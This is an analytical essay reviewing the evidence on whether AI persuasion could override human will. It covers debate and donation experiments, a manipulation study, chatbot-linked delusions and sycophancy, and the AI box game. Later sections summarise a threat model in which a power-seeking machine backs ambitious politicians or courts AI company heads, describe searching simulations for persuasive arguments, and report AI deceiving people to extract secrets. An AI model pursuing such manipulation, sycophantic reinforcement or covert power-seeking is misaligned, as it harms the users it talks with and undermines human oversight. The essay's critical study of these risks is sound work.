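The AI systems had an advantage in length and speed. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI limited to about the debaters' message length and reply time. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. The estimated difference between the limited version and the debaters was 0.0 points, and the true difference is probably no more than 1.7 points either way.

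The researchers think the unrestricted AI won because it could fit more information into a conversation. Using software, they counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. (The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.) The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

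This explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete. The experiment didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and it can't separate the effects of speed and length because the slowed AI differed from the unrestricted one in both. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the debaters' results. Coaching raised their number of claims by about 1.6, or 54%, to between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. Each of the debaters' claims must therefore have been more persuasive, or something else about their conversations helped. They may have chosen better arguments.

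Storytelling and good listening don't seem to have made the human persuaders more effective. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

People might close part of the gap in other settings. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, which also stopped the debaters from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared. Everyone was also typing to a stranger, and a friend or an in-person canvasser may have advantages that this setup removed.

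### Donations and what remained months later

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. Much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser.

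In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policy proposals again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

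Surprisingly, a 14-minute conversation still had an effect 10 months later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only saying what the researchers wanted to hear would not show such a lasting change. This is a good reply to the usual worry about demand characteristics, but it covers only the part of the effect that lasted. Some of the 11 points that faded may have come from people being agreeable right after someone had tried hard to convince them.

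These experiments are strongest as evidence of override in their comparison with people who get the same treatment without the technique, because the researchers assigned people at random to an AI, a human or an unrelated chat. The experiments don't meet the two conditions about the act itself, because few people would refuse on reflection to give 21p to a children's charity, and nobody thinks it harmful.

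Whether the AI persuaded most people is less clear. It beat the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, but an average shift of 14 points could come from most people moving a little or from a minority moving a lot. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of those who switched may have moved only a few points across the middle of the scale.

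### Persuasion with something to lose

A better test of override would have an AI try to get people to act against their own interests. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to this than Hackenburg's group. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund. In one version they told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency, and in another they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with arguments for the same side.

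In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 or its equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small bonus on their strategy, and more of them did so after talking to the model than after reading the cards. In the policy experiments, the model made people more willing to sign a petition but no more willing to give up part of their bonus for the cause. In the health experiments, it did not make them more willing to pay for a food supplement.

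Staking the bonus was not clearly against anyone's interests. The experimenters said the money could double, stay the same or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, people who staked it would gain about 17% on average. The investment was also fictitious, because the researchers did not think it ethical to cause real harm. Orne faced the same restriction with the snake and the acid, and because of it, this experiment does not meet the second condition either.

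When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its messages in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. But the instructions made it no better at changing what people did in any of the three areas. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, though possibly only because the model used them more when a conversation was already going badly.

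In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen describes a set of games in which people had a clearer reason to resist. The players, 16,000 in total, had an incentive to keep a secret if their chat partner was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems "superhuman" at getting such secrets out of people, but she gives no success rates. If players gave up the secret because they thought they were talking to a human, the AI deceived them, and they had no reason to think they were making a mistake. Such deception could be very useful to a criminal, but it is not override.

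A chatbot may have no effect on people's decisions if nobody tells it to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. On average, people offered £25.8 after discussing it with ChatGPT, £28.3 after discussing it with another participant, and £30.4 without discussing it. These differences could be due to chance. Yet people rated the chatbot's advice far more convincing than the human advice, so how convincing people find a chatbot can be a poor guide to how much it changes their decisions.

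Maier and colleagues also found that the chatbot adapted to the people it advised. When they asked it directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged only £36.7, almost the same as those human advisers suggested. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, makes a chatbot a weak persuader when the user has a sensible plan, but it could be dangerous for someone who has started to believe something false.

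### Delusions after long conversations

People who think minds are already hackable can point to chatbot users who developed delusions over weeks or months of conversation. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that the name is misleading because most reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can also include.

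These users talked with chatbots for far longer than the 14 minutes in the experiments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the records of 19 such users, which contain about 391,000 messages, or more than 20,000 per person. Nine of the users had developed nonsensical scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. Nine had discussed whether the AI was sentient, and four felt that they had supernatural powers. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

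*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of cases, which consists of 185 reports sent to a support group. Users sent 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent 90. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions, and in about half of these the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common belief was that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 17% mentioned the loss of a job, and four reports described a suicide.

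These reports show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it happens or what causes it. Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody checked their accounts. Before discussing their disagreements, the raters agreed only 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning and make no claim about causes.

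A chatbot could plausibly strengthen a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who always updates his beliefs in a mathematically correct way, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead him into delusion. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because it can still select which facts to mention.

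For example, suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. A chatbot gives him five supporting facts, and he considers each one twice as likely to turn up if they are spying as if they are not. Together, the facts would raise his estimate to about 78%. But if the chatbot would have found five supporting facts for any suspicion he brought to it, his estimate should have stayed at 10%.

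*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate how the user and the chatbot influence each other in delusional conversations. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages best explained why the delusional content continued, so sycophancy may not be the main problem. A chatbot that has told someone his theory is a breakthrough tends to keep treating it as one. This could make very long conversations especially risky, although the paper's evidence comes from analysing conversations, not from an experiment on users.

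Gausen describes a month-long experiment with 3,500 people in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. This is perhaps the closest any AI result so far has come to showing people acting against their own judgement. But people do the same with many habits, and nobody knows whether the participants would have refused the next conversation if they had reflected on it.

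### Illness before the chatbot

Many of the people in the best-known cases were already ill or under severe strain. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases from news reports, medical journals and court records, along with what had made each person vulnerable. One woman's schizophrenia was well controlled until a chatbot told her she did not have it and she stopped taking her medication. A 26-year-old woman came to believe she could use a chatbot to bring back a dead sibling. Before this began, she had a 36-hour sleep deficit and had started taking stimulants again.

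In the most extreme case on the list, a man went to Windsor with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The court heard that a chatbot had influenced him. The judge found that he was psychotic but still held him criminally responsible. As in Hardrup's case, it is very difficult to tell how much outside influence affected a mind that was probably already disturbed.

In two case reports, a chatbot may have made a patient's illness worse or harder to treat, but it did not start the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. Shah and Morrin attribute his mania to drugs and do not consider the chatbot the main cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old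 who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His doctors had diagnosed psychosis before he began to spend most evenings talking to a chatbot.

Among the people who reported their own experiences to the support group, 55% had a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The figure of 32% for all 185 reports is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. But the 55% includes people who reported harms other than delusions, and a history of anxiety or depression hardly explains why someone comes to believe that he has discovered faster-than-light travel. People without a diagnosis may still have been unwell. The man in another case from *Lost in Delusion* had no reported history of mental illness, but he had just been through a breakup and was taking ketamine.

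The timing of the harm is the most interesting evidence that the chatbots themselves contributed to it. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and in the same month ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations. A rise in delusions after a software change would be hard to explain by the users' earlier illnesses. But more people were using chatbots by then. The support group also began collecting these reports in August 2025, so people with recent troubles were probably the most likely to respond.

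Delusions have long featured new technology. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that in earlier decades patients believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Unlike a radio or television, a chatbot can reply to the patient, agree and add details of its own. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions arise when a vulnerable person interacts with a sycophantic chatbot. This seems the most likely explanation for many of the cases, but it is a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

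Better evidence would come from a clinic that asked every new patient with delusions about their chatbot use and compared them with similar people without delusions. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (May 2026) cited nothing more systematic than anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. Morrin and colleagues have since provided many more cases, but no comparison group.

### How rare the severe cases are

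OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* multiplies the first figure by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people.

This is a very large number of people who may need help, but it is not an estimate of how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Some people would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and many of them use ChatGPT. The company's detection system also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would come to 0.05% of users, or about 70% of everyone flagged. It presumably also misses some people who are ill. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the result significantly.

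The effect is far too rare to count as a technique that works on most people. Even if every flag was correct, ChatGPT caused every case, and the system flagged entirely different people each week, the total over a year would be less than 4% of users. A product used by hundreds of millions of people can do great harm at such rates, but someone who wanted to make a particular person delusional could not count on a chatbot to do it.

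The cases also fail the other conditions for override. The woman who stopped taking her medication acted on a false belief that she didn't need it and that stopping was harmless. Morrin and colleagues had no comparison group, so we don't know how many similar people would have become delusional without a chatbot. There was usually no persuader with a plan. The user and the chatbot seem to have developed the delusion together, and what the user did next was often unpredictable, which is closer to crashing a program than to taking control of it.

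Companies can also make chatbots less likely to feed a delusion. OpenAI reports that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 92% of its difficult test conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. The company designed the test and scored it automatically, and better answers don't prove that fewer users became ill. But if a chatbot's answers affect whether users become ill, the number of cases will depend partly on how companies train their systems, as well as on how vulnerable the users are.

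Morrin and colleagues did not record whether the people who developed delusions were unusually suggestible, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured suggestibility in such users. The Stanford scale may not be the right test, since the different kinds of suggestibility could be only weakly related. Ideally, researchers would test people before they start using chatbots heavily, because a person's score after months of delusion might reflect the illness rather than what made him vulnerable to it.

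## Whether limits on human persuaders also limit a much smarter one

In the published evidence, no hypnotist, advertiser, debater or chatbot has clearly overridden anyone's will. One possible explanation is that no words, sounds or images can do this to a human mind, in which case a machine much smarter than any human would fail too. Another is that it can be done, but no persuader who tried was skilful, knowledgeable or fast enough.

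### Why the limit might lie in people

Hypnosis provides the best evidence for a limit set by the person being influenced, because the response depends far more on the subject than on the hypnotist. Mostly the same people respond when retested 25 years later, and a taped induction works about as well as a live one. If the hypnotist's skill adds so little, a superhuman hypnotist might not add much either.

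Hypnosis also seems to need a willing subject. Similarly, a salesman who can sell a car to someone who came in to buy one may find it close to impossible to sell one to someone who doesn't want a car. Success with willing people is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to influence unwilling ones.

Sceptics sometimes arrange persuaders on a scale. A good car salesman is near the bottom, followed by a charismatic leader who gets people to devote their lives to a cause, and then the hypnotist of popular imagination, who gets people to do things they would never normally do. At the top is complete control, where a burst of noise makes a listener pick up an axe. A machine could plausibly match a charismatic leader, and could reach millions of people at once with a different message for each. A sceptic can consistently accept that and still doubt everything higher on the scale, because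 real hypnotists don't have the power of the imagined one.

Another argument is that little information passes through a conversation. A machine that can only send text can't hand over money or offer anyone a job, and it learns about the other person mainly from what they type. Sceptics compare it to a brilliant chess program that has to play with half its pieces. People's brains also differ in ways that a conversation doesn't reveal. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while running different operating systems, and an attack that takes over one will usually do nothing to the other.

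Even someone who could read a brain exactly might not be able to predict it for long, if small errors grow as they do in weather forecasts. Disrupting a brain is also probably easier than steering it. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and shine light on the exposed brain. Using only speech to make a person walk across a room and pick something up would be far harder.

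The argument about information is weaker than it sounds. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences, so Caplan can't know from experience that none of them would work on him. A short message can also have a large effect on someone who is disposed to respond to it. "Your daughter has been in an accident" will make most parents drop whatever they are doing, though it works by giving them a belief, and it is deception if the belief is false. The greater obstacle may be finding an effective message among an enormous number of useless ones, because people reveal very little about which messages came close to working.

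### Why the limit might lie in the persuader

The hypnotists and advertisers were all human and could try only a few approaches. Researchers have already used computer search to alter pictures in ways that change which animal people report seeing, with only a neural network as a stand-in for human vision. So a method might work on many people even though brains differ and cannot be read exactly.

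A reader commenting on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 online essay, suggests that a system able to simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. It could also sort people into groups and learn which arguments suit each group. Another reader objects that persuasion often depends on more than words. Charles Manson controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games, and the same sentence has a different effect coming from a large, frightening man than from a child. But this reader still expects that trying things out on a simulation would work.

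Testing persuasion on a simulation of someone would work only if the simulation were accurate about the behavior the persuader wanted. A simulation built from ordinary conversations might predict very well which film someone will choose but be wrong about whether they would rob their employer.

A system might also combine the strengths of many human persuaders. Any one preacher or salesman fails with most people, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. Suppose ten styles of persuasion each work on 10% of people. If the styles work independently, at least one would work on about 65% of people (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If they all work on the same 10%, combining them gains nothing. The evidence from hypnosis suggests a lot of overlap, since largely the same people respond to suggestions with or without an induction. Nobody seems to know how much overlap there is between people who join cults, people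 who fall for swindlers and people who follow a political leader.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mainly argues that a machine seeking power would not need superhuman persuasion. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte came to rule countries using only human abilities. A machine could back many ambitious people at once, concentrate on those who made progress, and wait years for a crisis. It could also try to win over the head of an AI company, who probably already expects good things from AI and whose products may reach almost a billion people.

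The essay answers the objection that such rulers were merely lucky by pointing out that most of them were unusually open and aggressive in seeking power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years beforehand. It argues that since this kind of ambition is rare in the population and common among dictators, it must have helped them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone can identify future dictators in advance. Ambition could improve a person's chances and still leave them very low, as buying a lottery ticket does. Backing many candidates would improve the odds, though candidates for the same office can't all win, and if one were exposed, everyone else could be put on guard.

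The friend whose views prompted the essay had made a similar point about society as a whole. Software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, but people notice when strange things happen and push back. This is a good reason to doubt that one trick could work on a whole country for long, but it is less reassuring about a single politician or executive who gets good private advice from a machine.

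As the essay argues, a machine might be able to gain power this way, but it would do so mostly through persuasion. A politician who takes a clever machine's advice, for example, takes it because he wants to win. The essay's evidence that people's minds can be taken over comes from chatbot users who developed delusions, and those cases don't meet the conditions for override.

### What small differences between persuaders can show

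Sceptics also point out that skill matters more in some activities than in others. Almost anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best player in the world is no better than a bright child. In chess, the best players are far ahead of everyone else. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses, because people are unpredictable and resist being pushed. Beyond a fairly modest level of skill, a salesman's results may depend mostly on finding the right customers and asking enough of them. Sceptics could take the almost identical scores that three hypnotists in Israel got from their subjects as a sign that all three had reached the limit of what any hypnotist could do.

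The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide a test of this reasoning. Someone who had seen only the results for the elite debaters would have known that they shifted agreement by 8.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points between debaters. If the debaters' abilities followed a bell curve, the best in a million would achieve about 11.6 points, so a ceiling of around 12 would have seemed reasonable. But the AI systems achieved 13.9 points, eight standard deviations above the average debater.

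The figure of 0.7 is uncertain, and the tournament winners, who averaged 7.2 points, probably had a standard deviation of about 2. If so, the best in a million would reach roughly 17 points, which would put the AI within the human range. But the spread would then be too wide to imply a ceiling.

The small differences between hypnotists are good evidence that ordinary variation in human skill matters little. They are poor evidence that nothing could do much better, because hypnotists may share limits, such as how fast they talk and how much they can remember about each person they hypnotize. Similarly, the fastest sprinters finish within a few tenths of a second of one another, but all of them are slower than a motorcycle. The debaters differed in talent but shared a limit too, since none of them could write 294 words in under a second.

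Two other findings suggest that being unwilling, or knowing that the persuader is a machine, is not enough to keep people safe. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal (25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable (75th percentile). Part of this difference may be because people who already agreed had less room to move, and opposing a housing policy is different from being unwilling to commit a crime. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

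### More claims, not better ones

The AI restricted to human speed and message length only tied with the coached debaters, even though its conversations were longer (6.4 exchanges compared with 4.7). The restriction mostly affected how informative people found the AI. Their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. The experiment gave no sign that the AI knew anything about human minds that the debaters didn't.

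This matters because people can read only so much. The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words in each of 6.5 exchanges, or roughly 1,900 words. Reading that takes 8 minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, and the median conversation lasted 14. Even if people had read without pause for all 14 minutes, they could have read only about 1.8 times as much text.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much more text would help. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, a difference of 1.6 doublings. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive, so each doubling added about 2.6 points. Filling all 14 minutes with text would therefore raise the effect from 13.9 points to about 16. Shifting average agreement by 50 points would take 14 doublings from 37 claims, or about 600,000 claims. A person would have to read day and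 night for three months to get through that many claims at the AI's usual length.

This last figure stretches the trend far beyond the data, and the effect of the first claims would fade long before the last ones arrived, so it isn't a prediction. It does show that a better persuader could not produce very large effects just by making more claims. Such a persuader would need much more persuasive claims, or something other than claims. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every day.

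The AI systems in these experiments were general-purpose products, so a system trained specifically to persuade might do better. The experiments measured the effect of nearly 19,000 conversations, which weakens some sceptics' objection that nobody could train such a system because there is no practical way to measure how persuasive each answer was. The UK's AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train a persuasive model. Such training would target what people say they believe a few minutes later, and might not help much with getting them to act against their own judgement.

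### How much a failed experiment rules out

Suppose a hypnotist tries a new method on six people, and all of them refuse to do what he asks. If the method works on a proportion *p* of people, the chance that all six refuse is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.39. By the usual 5% standard of evidence, six failures rule out only methods that work on more than about 39% of people. The table gives the equivalent figure for larger experiments.

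| People tested, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If everyone in a large experiment refuses, the true rate of compliance could still be as high as about three divided by the number of people, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 refusals, and no hypnosis experiment comes close to that number for an act people believed to be really harmful. Most of the groups in Orne and Evans's experiment had six people, and the most suggestible group that Levitt and his colleagues tried to bribe had twelve. The calculation also assumes that the people tested are a random sample, and it covers only the method the experimenter tried, so failures with one script are not direct evidence about a different one.

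None of this is evidence that an effective method exists. A method that failed on six people may well fail on everyone. There is also a great deal of informal evidence against an effective method, since swindlers, recruiters and preachers have had strong reasons to look for words that work on anybody. If a simple phrase could make most people hand over their savings, someone would probably have found it. This evidence is much weaker against messages so complicated, or so specific to one person, that no human would have come up with them.

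### Rare successes among a billion users

A method of persuasion that rarely works can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a method works on one person in 10,000 and a chatbot uses it on a billion people, it will work on about 100,000 of them. A hypnotist who tried it on five new people every day would need more than five years, on average, to get his first success, and he would probably attribute it to something unusual about the subject.

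A method like this would not be override as defined here, because it does not work on most people. But 100,000 people could do a lot of damage if each transferred money or leaked a password. The persuader could not choose who the 100,000 were, however, and many of them might have no access to anything useful. If it needed to win over one of 50 particular officials, its chance would be only about 0.5%.

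The persuader would also fail with 999.9 million people. If one in a thousand of them complained about what the chatbot had tried to make them do, it would draw about a million complaints. It could avoid this by approaching only people who seemed likely to respond, but it would first have to be able to recognise them.

A method that rarely works is also hard to improve. Suppose a new version succeeds with two people in 10,000 instead of one. The persuader would have to try each version on about 235,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A billion users would allow roughly 2,000 such comparisons, which is very few for a search through all possible conversations. The persuader could avoid this problem if smaller reactions, such as hesitation or curiosity, reliably showed that a message was close to working.

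Many people already choose to talk to chatbots, so reaching a billion people is plausible. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from people who aren't being paid, and that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

### Talking a machine out of its box

In the AI box experiment, a role-playing game, one player pretends to be a very intelligent AI confined to a computer, and the other pretends to be its guard. The AI player tries to persuade the guard, through an exchange of text messages, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, played the AI in the best-known games. Some people take the AI players' victories as proof that an AI could escape using only text.

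The reported results are mixed. LessWrong's *AI Persuasion*, an index of posts on a discussion site, lists a post by a player called Tuxedage who "attempted the AI Box Experiment (and lost)", and another in which he played again and "lost both games". In a separate post, a different player promises to explain how to win "sometimes". We can't work out a success rate from reports like these, because players choose which games to write about. Even if Tuxedage played the AI in all three games, three losses would only rule out a success rate above 63%.

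A victory would not prove much either. The guard knows he is exchanging messages with another person and that nothing dangerous will happen if he gives in. He is in much the same position as the Sydney students with the snake. He may let the AI out because he likes an argument, or because he thinks a surprising result would make people take the danger seriously. The experiment also lacks a comparison group of guards whose opponent only asks politely to be let out. The guards volunteered, and probably find the idea of a persuasive AI more believable than most people do.

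The games are also a poor guide to the abilities of a real superintelligence, because a human plays the superintelligence. A guard who holds out against Yudkowsky might not hold out against something much cleverer. Sceptics point out that prisoners seldom talk their way out of prison, though they are as intelligent as their guards and have every reason to try. This is better evidence than the games because the guards know that the prisoners are real. But prisons also have locks, rules and several guards who watch one another, so prisoners may stay inside more because of these safeguards than because any one guard resists persuasion.

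The game would be more informative if the guard had something to lose, as in the secret-keeping games that Gausen describes. But deceiving a guard about who is asking is easier than getting him to release a prisoner he recognises.

### A prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep it under control. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, quotes the prediction about persuasion in full.

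They reason that some tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that humans already perform close to the best possible level on them. They make an exception for tasks such as chess, where speed is a serious human limitation. They also criticise earlier tests of AI persuasion. Some only asked people whether they believed a claim, with no consequences for their answer, and others let people give up a £20 bonus to charity. Since people often give to charity willingly, such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

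*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that both predictions are "already being falsified". On persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. It also cites the man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and suicides linked to chatbots, including those of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man.

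This evidence doesn't falsify the prediction about persuasion. People who change their minds in a debate aren't acting against their own interests. The suicides are much more serious, but nobody has compared these chatbots with trained humans, and it is hard to tell how much the conversations contributed to the deaths. A chatbot can be dangerous to a vulnerable person without being better than a human at persuading people to harm themselves.

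The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer, because the AI beat trained, well-paid humans. But they measured only one behaviour, giving away part of a £1 bonus, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test applies too. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low and that results might differ for larger decisions. They also tested individuals rather than teams, and nobody could paste in prepared text, so the humans lacked some of the help allowed under the prediction.

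These experiments weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. If trained humans had been close to the limit of what any persuader could do in a text conversation, the AI could not have beaten them so clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the AI won on speed, which they had already named as a human weakness, and that its lead disappeared at human speed. That is fair, but they would be conceding that persuasion by text depends partly on speed, and criminals who use AI to deceive people would have no reason to slow it down.

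Their prediction about forecasting looks closer to being proved wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that language models have already passed the median member of the public and, on the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line, will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, another 2026 essay, reports that in May 2026 general-purpose AI systems were approaching the combined forecast of users on the forecasting website Metaculus but were still far behind its professional forecasters. These results left out systems built specifically for forecasting, which might do better.

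World events are noisy and hard to predict, so progress in forecasting is a reason to be cautious about claims that humans are near the limit in other noisy areas. But forecasters find out whether they were right, and developers can use thousands of past questions to improve a system, while researchers can't ethically test on thousands of people which arguments would get them to harm themselves.

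Fraud may provide the first good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because swindlers already make a living by getting people to act against their own interests. The prediction would be wrong if AI-run scams took more money per person contacted than scams run by experienced swindlers. Even then, most victims would have been deceived, and would have refused if they had known where their money was going.
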